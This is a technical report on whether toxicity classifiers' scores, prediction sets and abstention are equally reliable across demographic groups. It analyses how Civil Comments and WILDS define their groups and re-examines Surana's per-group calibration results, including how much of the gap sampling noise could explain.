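# Fairness of uncertainty estimates across demographic groups in toxic comment classification

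## What does it mean for a toxicity classifier's uncertainty to be reliable?

A toxicity classifier takes the text of an online comment and returns a toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the comment is to be toxic. News sites, forums and social networks use these classifiers because they receive far more comments than their staff can read. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built the best-known classifier, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the conversation. But annotators could label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out in a review of 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's tool. In nearly all of this research, the "correct" label of a comment is whatever such annotators decided.

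A moderation system can use a toxicity classifier's uncertainty estimates to decide which comments need human review. It acts automatically when the classifier is confident and sends uncertain cases to a person. This catches many of the classifier's mistakes if its confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. But if its confidence is reliable for comments overall and misleading for comments that mention Muslims or that speakers of African-American English wrote, the system will act on mistakes that affect those groups without sending them to a person.

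### From comment to decision

Suppose a reader comments under a news story about school meals, "As a Muslim mother I think this article is idiotic," and the classifier scores the comment 0.62. Separate software then applies thresholds the site has chosen. It removes comments that score 0.9 or above, publishes those that score 0.1 or below, and queues the rest for a moderator, so this comment goes into the queue. If the word "Muslim" had pushed the score up to 0.92, the software would have removed the comment without a moderator seeing it.

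Large platforms divide the work in the same way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Most removals on Facebook and Instagram happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*.

Moderators can read only part of the queue, so its order matters too. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the common practice of sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending them the comments scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least sure. A comment scored 0.97 comes near the top of the queue under the toxicity rule but near the bottom under the uncertainty rule, which in effect leaves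 the decision to the classifier.

### The systems in use

Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers for moderation since about 2016 (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). In the older design, engineers fine-tune a general language model, such as Google's BERT, on thousands of labelled comments, and the resulting classifier learns the moderation policy only from those examples. In the newer design, a language model is prompted with a written policy and a comment, and returns a verdict. A site can then change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a freely downloadable model of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the prompted model is too slow and expensive to run on all content.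 In some areas, OpenAI internally uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a reasoning model to examine.

A fine-tuned classifier is built to output a score. The OpenAI model outputs a conclusion and its reasoning, so anyone who wants a probability has to derive one, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting the verdicts. The resulting number may not be a reliable probability.

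Meta has made the largest documented move to language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on contractors and was testing tools built on these models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) commits to switching only where the new system has consistently beaten the old one in tests, and leaves policy and final appeals over disabled accounts to people. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by the middle of the year.

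Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional. Both accounts could be true, because errors can fall on average while rising for some users.

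Smaller sites mostly relied on ready-made tools, especially Perspective API, the free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners, 18 languages and almost two billion uses a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests only until February and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software are already discussing language models as the replacement.

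Perspective's influence will continue after the service ends. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Older findings about Perspective need dates because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

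### Three ways to express uncertainty

The simplest way to express uncertainty is to read the score itself as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among comments with a score of p, annotators labelled a fraction p toxic. The mother's comment scored 0.62, so if the classifier is calibrated, annotators labelled 62 of every 100 comments with that score toxic.

Many toxicity scores cannot be read as the probability that a comment is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a balance found in hardly any real comment section. If the scores were accurate probabilities for that dataset, a score of 0.7, a cut-off that researchers have often used, meant odds of 7 to 3 that a comment was toxic. If only the proportion of toxic comments changes, to one for every nine harmless ones, the odds fall by a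 factor of nine to 7 to 27, a probability of about 21%.

Uncertainty can also be expressed as a prediction set, the set of labels that a method cannot rule out. For "Thanks, lovely recipe" the set might be {non-toxic}. For the mother's comment it might contain both labels, which means that the correct label is uncertain. The set can also be empty, when neither label fits. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier and a held-out labelled sample. It lets the site choose in advance how often the sets should contain the correct label, for example 90% of the time.

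The last form is abstention, in which the system doesn't decide automatically because the model's confidence is low. The thresholds in the example already work this way. Confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score, and the site lets the model decide only when confidence is at least 0.9. A comment with a score of 0.05 has a confidence of 0.95, so the site publishes it immediately. The mother's comment has a confidence of 0.62, so it waits for a person to decide.

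"Coverage" means the share of comments whose prediction set contains the correct label in work on conformal prediction, but the share of comments that the model decides itself in work on abstention. A system can easily have 95% coverage in the first sense and 60% in the second, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake a statement about workload for one about correctness. From here on, "coverage" has only the conformal meaning, and "decided share" means the share of comments that the model decides.

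### Ambiguous comments and scarce data

A score near the middle can come from two kinds of uncertainty, which Kivlichan and colleagues call data and model uncertainty and statisticians also call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the comment and the people who label it. Some annotators find it rude to call an article idiotic, while others consider it ordinary criticism, and more ratings would not resolve the disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. For example, the training data may lack a slang word or include very few harmless comments in which someone mentions being Muslim.

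One way to tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of the classifier and compare their scores. Kivlichan and colleagues use ten copies of BERT, or one copy run ten times with random parts switched off. If five copies all give a comment a score of 0.5, each rates it as equally likely to be toxic or not, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they instead return 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the spread is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the training data did not determine how to score the comment.

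A single number is more convenient for ranking a review queue, so Kivlichan and colleagues average the copies' scores to get p and use p × (1 − p) as the total uncertainty. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p nears 0 or 1. Both comments in the example get 0.25. That does not harm the queue, but it hides why the classifier is unsure, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. The developer should collect more of a small group's comments if the classifier is unsure because it has seen few of them, but extra comments will not help if it is unsure because annotators disagree about them.

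Even aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input. Perspective scores a text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this information would distinguish reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, from the attacks they resemble. Seemingly inherent ambiguity in a group's speech can therefore result from the designers leaving out this context.

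### Reliability for a group

Each form of uncertainty has its own standard of reliability for a group, whether the group is people mentioned in comments, people who write them or people who judge them.

The standard for reliable scores is equal calibration, which means that P(toxic | score = p, group = g) = p for every score p and every group g. A score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of toxicity, whichever group the comment concerns. Having the same error for every group is not enough, because scores that are 0.2 too high for every group are still unreliable.

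Prediction sets are reliable across groups when they have equal coverage. If the site chose 90%, the sets should contain the correct label for 90% of the comments in each group. The size of the sets also matters, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one, so a method can reach its target for a group by returning both labels more often.

When a classifier can abstain and leave comments to moderators, its uncertainty is equally reliable across groups if, in each group, it misclassifies the same fraction of the comments it decides alone. Even then, it may decide a different share of each group's comments. If it decides 90% of one group's comments and 50% of another's, the second group has to wait for a moderator five times as often.

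Accuracy, the share of comments that the classifier gets right, does not guarantee that its uncertainty is reliable. Suppose a site removes every comment that scores above 0.5, and the classifier scores 100 comments from each of two groups. In each group, it gives 50 comments a score of 0.8 and the other 50 a score of 0.2.

| | Toxic among the 50 comments at 0.8 | Toxic among the 50 comments at 0.2 | Correct decisions |
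|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Group B | 30 | 0 | 80 of 100 |

Accuracy is 80% for both groups. Group A's scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the comments scored 0.8 are toxic, as are 20% of those scored 0.2. For Group B the true rates are 60% and zero, so every score is 0.2 too high. The site removes ten harmless comments from Group A and lets ten toxic ones through, while all twenty mistakes in Group B are removals of harmless comments. A moderation team that expects a score of 0.8 to be right 80% of the time will find it right only 60% of the time for Group B.

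Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. If 30% of the comments in Group B are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment in the group a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for that group but cannot separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

### Why identity words matter

Toxicity classifiers are known to produce scores that are too high for some groups. Hartmann and colleagues recount early evaluations, published in 2018 by Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, in which harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were rated toxic merely for naming an identity. This happens because people who write abuse often name the group they are attacking, so words like "gay" or "Muslim" appear in the toxic comments in the training data more often than chance would predict. Standard training minimises average error without regard to groups, so the classifier learns to use any word that helps predict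 the label, and these words then raise the scores of harmless comments too. Hartmann and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite error, with Perspective missing hate against marginalised groups, especially when it is implicit.

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) uses about 450,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments on English-language news sites. Annotators had labelled about 28% of the comments concerning black people toxic, against about 11% overall. Higher average scores for comments concerning black people therefore don't by themselves make a classifier miscalibrated. It becomes miscalibrated when the link between identity and toxicity changes, as it may between a hostile forum and a welcoming one.

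To test how heavily a classifier relies on that link, Adragna and colleagues built artificial datasets. In 80% to 90% of the training comments, toxicity matched the mention of an identity, meaning that comments were toxic if they mentioned one and harmless if they didn't. In the test data, the two matched in only 10% of comments. Half the comments in each dataset were toxic, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. With standard training, accuracy for the "black" identity fell from 85.3% on data with the training pattern to 48.2% on the reversed data. An alternative training method, designed to ignore associations that vary between datasets, reached 58.1% on the reversed data, partly by relying on comment length, which is also a poor reason to call a comment toxic.

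The reversal is far harsher than anything a news site is likely to face, and the classifier was a simple logistic regression on ready-made sentence representations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a deployed system. The drop in accuracy also varied by identity. Under standard training, accuracy started between 83% and 85% for every group, then fell on the reversed data to 48.6% for comments about Muslims, 55.7% for those about LGBTQ people and 63.0% for those about neurodiverse people.

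## Which groups do the benchmarks compare?

Much of the evidence on whether toxicity scores are equally reliable across groups comes from Civil Comments, the dataset of news-site comments that Adragna and colleagues used. Researchers have divided these comments into groups in several ways, so a comment about a Black Muslim woman can count towards three groups in one study and only one in another. The term "background" comments can also have different meanings in different studies.

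### Building Civil Comments

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1,804,875 comments with toxicity labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The comments date from 2015 to 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". A comment's toxicity score is the fraction of annotators who called it toxic. Most researchers convert this score to a yes-or-no label with a threshold of 0.5, which makes 8% of the comments toxic.

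Accounts differ on how many people annotated each comment. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* reports that most comments had up to ten annotators and some had more, while a widely reused version of the benchmark lists at least ten for every comment.

Only about 450,000 of the comments also have identity labels. Annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by ticking identities on a list. The published list has 23 options under gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Annotators can catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". But the identity labels are also fractions, so if only four of ten annotators notice that a comment refers to Muslims, a cutoff of 0.5 marks the comment as not mentioning Muslims.

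The 450,000 comments are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues chose some of them using models trained on earlier identity labels, so that annotators would often see comments that mention identities. The annotated comments are also more likely to be toxic than the rest. Adragna and colleagues reported that about 11% of them were toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset.

### Sixteen overlapping groups

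*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, groups comments in a way that later studies have reused. Its toxic comment benchmark contains only comments with identity labels. Of these 448,000 comments, 269,038 are for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. All comments on the same article go into the same set, so a classifier cannot do well in testing just because it has seen the rest of the discussion.

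Koh and colleagues chose eight identities and split each by the toxicity label, which gives 16 groups. The test set contains the following numbers of comments:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic | Toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% |
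| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% |

The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The 16 group sizes add up to 71,854, so at least 61,928 test comments, or 46%, mention none of the eight identities and belong to no group. The true number is higher because the total counts some comments more than once.

The split by label separates two kinds of error, flagging harmless comments and missing toxic ones, which a single accuracy figure would combine. In *WILDS*, a classifier with standard training correctly labels 92.2% of all test comments, but only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention "other religions".

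The same split makes the 16 groups useless for measuring calibration. Every comment in the group "toxic, mentions Muslims" is toxic by definition, so the observed toxic rate is 100% whether the classifier scores the comments 0.3 or 0.9. To check calibration, researchers have to recombine the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities. Coverage can still be measured within the 16 groups. For toxic comments that mention Muslims, it is the share whose prediction set contains "toxic".

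A moderation system also cannot look up a special threshold for "non-toxic comments that mention Muslims", because a new comment has no toxicity label. It has no human identity labels either, although *WILDS* describes these as relatively easy to predict. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) works around the missing labels by considering each possible toxicity label in turn and estimating, from that label and the classifier's output, how likely the comment would be to belong to each group.

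### Other ways to divide the comments

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies abstention with only four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Christianity. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention Christianity, has 2,446 of the 269,038 training comments.

Christianity is an unusual choice because comments that mention it tend to be harmless. Only 9% of the test comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 32% of those that mention Black people. A classifier that relies on this pattern misses attacks in comments about Christians and flags harmless comments about Black people. Jones and colleagues' finding for their worst group is therefore evidence about missed abuse, but it is weak evidence about whether abstention protects harmless comments about Muslims or gay people.

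Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, use broader categories. They compare comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, and do the same for race and gender. Most of the narrower groups make up well under 1% of their data, and the groups overlap heavily. For example, 40% of the test comments that mention men also mention women.

A single score for a broad category such as religion can hide large differences between the groups within it. Baldini and colleagues compared BERT's error rates on comments that mention a group with its error rates on other comments. They measured the gap in the share of toxic comments caught and the gap in the share of harmless comments flagged, and took the larger. This gap was 0.18 for religion as a whole, but 0.20 for comments that mention Muslims and 0.06 for those that mention Jewish people.

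Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, starts from the full 1.8 million comments and draws a sample of 200,000, of which 20,000 form the test set. Surana assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, combined with its toxicity label, and reports no results for identities with fewer than 50 test comments, such as Hindus and atheists. Eight remain:

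| Identity mentioned | Test comments |
|---|---|
| Female | 566 |
| Male | 506 |
| Christian | 474 |
| White | 276 |
| Muslim | 247 |
| Black | 146 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 |
| Jewish | 83 |

These groups and the 18,217 background comments add up to 20,644, which is 644 more than the test set contains. That would be impossible under a strict first-identity rule. Most likely, Surana applied the rule to form groups for training, then counted each comment under every identity it mentions when measuring results.

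### One comment in five groupings

Take the comment "My neighbour, a Black Muslim woman, runs the best bakery in town." Suppose the annotators all noticed the three identities and agreed that the comment is harmless.

| Grouping | Where the comment belongs | If annotators had called it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Borkan and colleagues | Female, Muslim and Black | No change |
| *WILDS* | Non-toxic female, non-toxic Muslim and non-toxic Black | The three toxic groups |
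| Jones and colleagues | Non-toxic, no mention of Christianity | Toxic, no mention of Christianity |
| Baldini and colleagues | Religion, race and gender | No change |
| Surana, in training | Non-toxic, with one of Black, Muslim or female | Toxic, with the same identity |

Jones and colleagues put the neighbour's comment in the same group as a harmless remark about football. If the neighbour were Christian, the comment would move to a different group in their study, but not in the study by Baldini and colleagues, who count any religion.

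Under the first-identity rule, the comment's group depends on the order of its identities. If "first" means first in the text, the comment belongs to the Black group, but describing her as "a Muslim woman who is Black" would move it to the Muslim group. Annotators ticked identities on a list and did not mark where each one occurred, so "first" probably means whichever of the comment's identities the program checks first, in an order unrelated to the comment.

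None of the five groupings has a separate group for Black Muslim women. In *WILDS*, a comment about them counts in the Black, Muslim and female groups, and most comments in each of those groups are about other people. A classifier could be reliable on average for comments that mention each identity and still be unreliable for comments that mention all three.

### Combinations, merged categories and small groups

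Koh and colleagues trained one model with a group for every combination of the eight identities and the toxicity label, or 2⁹ = 512 groups. It performed about as well as their other models trained with group DRO, the method that focuses on the worst-performing group. But they did not measure accuracy on the combinations, because *WILDS* has too few comments for reliable estimates.

The test set may contain too few comments about some combinations of groups to estimate coverage precisely. Of the 133,782 test comments, 3.6% mention Black people, 5.2% mention Muslims and 12.3% mention women. If these mentions were independent, about 31 comments would mention all three groups. The real number is probably higher, since mentions of different groups tend to occur together, as they do for men and women. Still, if the true coverage of the prediction sets were 90% for this combination, an estimate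 from 31 comments could easily be off by about 11 percentage points.

Researchers can get around the shortage by generating sentences from templates, which can produce any number of comments about Black Muslim women. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective on 77,000 such sentences, half of them toxic, using 50 identity terms. They found more bias, and more variation between identities, in real comments than in the template sentences. A good result on templates is therefore weak evidence that a classifier handles real comments about the same people well.

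Merging categories makes groups larger but loses detail. The "LGBTQ" group in *WILDS* combines the homosexual, bisexual and transgender categories with the "other" categories for sexual orientation and gender. In the full dataset, 10,997 comments mention homosexual people and 2,499 mention transgender people, so results for the merged group mostly reflect comments about gay men and lesbians. Comments that mention homosexual people are also toxic more often than those that mention transgender people (28% compared with 21%).

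"Other religions" combines Jewish people, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and everyone in the original "other religion" category. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's scores were skewed most towards toxicity for comments about the groups attacked most online, and they name Jewish people as one of these groups. Combining comments about Jewish people with comments about atheists or Buddhists could hide such an error. The eight identities also leave out Asian and Latino people and people with disabilities. Koh and colleagues dropped mental illness for lack of data, though they note that accuracy seemed higher for it than for the other groups.

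Merging groups makes the estimates more precise. The smallest of the 16 groups in *WILDS* has 520 test comments, which gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points if coverage is 90%. The margin is about 6.5 points for the 83 comments about Jewish people in Surana's test set. Toxic comments, which are needed to measure missed abuse, are even scarcer. Surana's test set has fewer than 50 for each of the Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay or lesbian groups, so Surana reports no result for them on one measure of how well the classifier separates a group's toxic comments from harmless background comments.

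### What "background" contains

Borkan and colleagues define the background as every comment that does not mention the group under study, so the comment about the neighbour counts as background when they examine mentions of men or of Jewish people. Surana uses "background" for comments that mention no identity, which seems like a cleaner comparison.

However, Surana's background almost certainly includes comments that nobody checked for identities. In the test set, 506 of 20,000 comments (2.5%) mention men. That matches the share in the full dataset, where Borkan and colleagues count 44,484 such comments among 1.8 million. Among the 450,000 comments with identity labels, the share is about 10%, so a test set drawn only from those would contain about 2,000 comments that mention men.

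About three quarters of the comments in the full dataset have no identity labels. If Surana's test set was drawn from the full dataset, it would include some 15,000 of these unlabeled comments. They would make up about four fifths of its 18,217 background comments, which are treated as mentioning no identity, even though some may mention one that was never labeled.

This could distort comparisons in either direction. Some unchecked comments surely mention Muslims or gay people, and if the classifier's scores are less reliable for those comments, including them makes the background look worse and the gap between groups look smaller. But the comments with identity labels also differ from the others in how Borkan and colleagues selected them and in how toxic they are, so part of a gap between an identity group and the background may come from that selection rather than identity. A fairer baseline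 would be comments that annotators checked and found to mention no identity. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out unchecked comments.

### Who is mentioned, who writes and who judges

All of these groupings are based on the people a comment mentions. Other datasets group comments by author or annotator, and each kind of grouping tests a different aspect of fairness.

| Kind of group | What decides membership | Question it can answer |
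|---|---|---|
| Mention group | The identities in the text | Is the classifier's uncertainty less reliable for comments about some people? |
| Author group | Who wrote the comment, or in which dialect | Is it less reliable for comments by some people, whatever they write about? |
| Annotator group | Who labelled the comment | Does it fit some people's judgement of toxicity better than others'? |

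Annotators for Civil Comments recorded which identities each comment refers to, so "Muslims should go home" gets the label "Muslim" whoever wrote it. Researchers sometimes confuse these identities with those of the commenters. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes the labels as the gender, race and religion of the comments' authors, and *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* treats them as a sign that commenters have disclosed their own identity.

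A commenter can belong to the group the comment mentions. The Muslim mother who called an article idiotic does, but the person whose neighbour runs a bakery may not. If the mother then writes about parking fees, that comment is not in the Muslim mention group, although its removal would affect her just as much. A study of mention groups therefore cannot show whether a site removes more harmless comments by Muslims than by other users.

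Researchers who study author groups need to know who wrote each comment, but anonymous comment sections do not reveal this. Dialect can serve as a substitute. *WILDS* cites research in which language software worked less well on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English in tasks such as parsing sentences, identifying languages and correcting spelling. A similar gap in toxicity classification is plausible, but that research did not measure it. Dialect is also an imperfect guide to identity, because many members of a group do not write in the dialect associated with it, and those who do may not use it in every comment.

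Another option is to group comments by account. A different benchmark in *WILDS*, which tests how well models predict star ratings from the text of Amazon product reviews, groups reviews this way. It measures accuracy separately for each reviewer and reports the 10th percentile, the accuracy that the model meets or exceeds for nine in ten reviewers. A site could apply the same method to its commenters without asking anyone's race or religion. It would learn that the classifier works poorly for some users, but not whether those users belong to the same demographic group.

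The correct label for a comment can depend on which group of annotators judges it, even though the comment and its score stay the same. Suppose 62% of white male annotators call comments like the mother's toxic, but only 40% of non-white women do. A score of 0.62 for these comments is then well calibrated to the men's judgements but too high for the women's. The toxicity fraction in Civil Comments cannot show this difference because it gives only the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, not who they were.

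Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, use two collections that do record the annotators' gender and ethnicity:

| | SBIC | CREHate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 44,671 | 1,580 |
| Individual labels | 146,254 | 42,546 |
| Average labels per message | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| Labels that differ from the majority's | 4.9% | 9.7% |

Urbinati and colleagues divide the annotators of two datasets, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and CREHate, into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. SBIC is older than CREHate, for which researchers collected new labels for messages from existing hate speech datasets.

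The number of labels per message limits the comparisons each collection allows. A message with three labels cannot have one from each of the four groups, so most comparisons in SBIC involve groups that read partly different messages. If non-white women disagree with a classifier more often, the reason may be that they judge differently or that they received harder messages. CREHate has about 27 labels per message, which would be six or seven from each group if the groups were equally large, so it allows comparisons on the same text. But its 1,580 messages are too few to also split the results finely by the identities mentioned in them.

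The four annotator groups also hide differences among their members. "Non-white" combines people of every other ethnicity, who may disagree with one another as much as with white annotators. Urbinati and colleagues point out that almost no non-binary people labelled either collection.

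## Does the same toxicity score mean the same probability for every group?

Researchers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE) for each mention group to check whether a toxicity score means the same thing across groups. On Civil Comments, Surana found a higher ECE for every identity tested than for background comments. However, ECE tends to be higher in small samples even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, which could explain much of the difference.

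### Computing the calibration error

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts a group's comments into bins by score. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average score and the share of comments that annotators labelled toxic. ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more comments:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − toxic share in bin b|

Here n is the number of comments in the group and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a group has 200 comments, and 40 of them score between 0.60 and 0.67, with an average of 0.63. If annotators labelled 18 of the 40 toxic, the toxic share is 0.45, and the gap between it and the average score is 0.18. The bin holds a fifth of the comments, so it adds 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 to the group's ECE.

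Because the formula uses absolute values, an ECE of 0.1 does not show whether scores are too high or too low. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the comments score 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, the bin's gap is zero. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) rejects ECE partly because using a fixed number of bins can understate the true error.

### One classifier, three ways to train it

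Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, into three classifiers, using 160,000 comments for training and another 20,000 for validation. The classifiers differ only in how much weight each comment had in training.

With standard training, the classifier labeled about 95% of the test comments correctly and had an overall ECE of 0.013, computed with 15 equal-width bins. The low ECE mostly reflects the background comments, which make up 91% of the test set. The table shows the background ECE under each training method and how far each identity group's ECE is above or below it.

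| | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of background comments | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Gap: female | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| Gap: Christian | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
| Gap: male | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| Gap: Muslim | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gap: white | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Gap: Black | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Gap: gay or lesbian | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
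| Gap: Jewish | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |

Surana's reweighted training groups comments by identity and label, then gives each comment a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, up to a limit of 50. The few toxic comments that mention Jewish people therefore count for as much in total as the more numerous harmless ones, unless their weight reaches the limit.

Reweighting made the gaps larger for every identity and roughly tripled them for comments that mention white or Black people. The classifier more likely became overconfident in both directions than raised its scores overall. Reweighting gave toxic comments far more influence in training, which could have raised scores, but the average score of harmless comments that mention white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129. The classifier's ECE for comments that mention white people was 0.257, and its error rate for them was 21.7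 percentage points above the background's. ECE comes close to the error rate when a classifier scores nearly every comment close to 0 or 1, whether or not it is right.

During training, group DRO multiplies each group's weight by exp(0.001 × the group's loss) after every batch of comments, so weight moves towards the groups on which the classifier does worst. The gaps nearly vanished, but only because the background's ECE rose to 0.118, leaving the scores about equally unreliable for everyone.

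This is weak evidence about group DRO in general. Surana had lowered the adjustment rate from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilise training, and the background still held 83% of the weight. The estimates for the small groups are also too imprecise to rule out large gaps. For comments that mention Jewish people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.024 to +0.122.

One of the group DRO figures must also be wrong, or have been computed with different bins. Surana reports an overall ECE of 0.134, but an overall ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the ECEs of the groups in the data. ECE was 0.118 for the background and no higher than 0.145 for any identity group, so the overall figure should be at most about 0.12.

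Surana recommends reweighting over group DRO, partly for its better calibration. Reweighting is better calibrated on the test set as a whole, with an ECE of 0.042. But on comments that mention white or Black people, it was the worst calibrated of the three methods, with an ECE of about 0.26, compared with about 0.14 for group DRO.

### Why a temperature or separate thresholds did not help

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a classifier's scores after training. It divides the logarithm of each comment's odds by a constant T, the temperature. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.5 does not change.

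Surana looked for the temperature between 0.5 and 5 that gave the lowest loss on the validation comments. For all three classifiers it was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. Under standard training this makes sense, because 91% of the comments are background comments, whose scores are already well calibrated. A temperature that improved the scores of the other 9% would have made the background scores worse.

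For group DRO, the problem is probably that scores had shifted upwards. Most harmless comments that mention white, Muslim or gay people got higher scores than under standard training. Temperature scaling cannot lower all scores, because it moves those above 0.5 and those below it in opposite directions. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, can undo such a shift, but Surana did not test it. It is still surprising that three classifiers with such different calibration had exactly the same best temperature.

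Surana also chose a separate decision threshold for each identity to bring each group's error rate closer to the background's. A threshold changes how a comment is classified but not its score, so this cannot make a score of 0.8 mean the same probability of toxicity for two groups. With standard training, the difference in error rate from the background fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points for comments that mention white people, and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 points for those that mention Muslims.

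No threshold works well if harmless and toxic comments have similar scores. Among comments that mention white people, a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one only 76% of the time, compared with 94% in the whole test set. Raising the threshold for these comments flags fewer harmless ones but misses more toxic ones. The thresholds may also have fitted chance patterns in the validation set, which was no larger than the test set and so probably had only about 250 comments that mention Muslims.

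### How much of the gap is noise?

Suppose a bin holds three comments, each correctly scored as having a one-in-three chance of being toxic. The observed toxic share matches the score only if exactly one of them is toxic, which happens 44% of the time. Otherwise there is a gap, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, so they don't cancel across bins.

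For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected gap in a bin is roughly √(2p(1 − p) / (πn_b)), where p is the probability that a comment in the bin is toxic. The expected ECE is therefore about

Σ (n_b / n) × √(2p(1 − p) / (πn_b))

Surana's test set has 83 comments that mention Jewish people. Their score distribution is unknown, but suppose 50 fall in the lowest bin, with p = 0.03, and the other 33 are spread over the remaining 14 bins, with p(1 − p) averaging 0.2. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the lowest bin would then contribute about 0.01 to the group's expected ECE and the other 14 together about 0.09. The total is about 0.10, compared with the 0.144 that Surana reports.

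If the scores are distributed in the same way in every group, the expected ECE shrinks with the square root of the group's size:

| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Reported ECE | Expected ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 566 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
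| Black | 146 | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | 0.083 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
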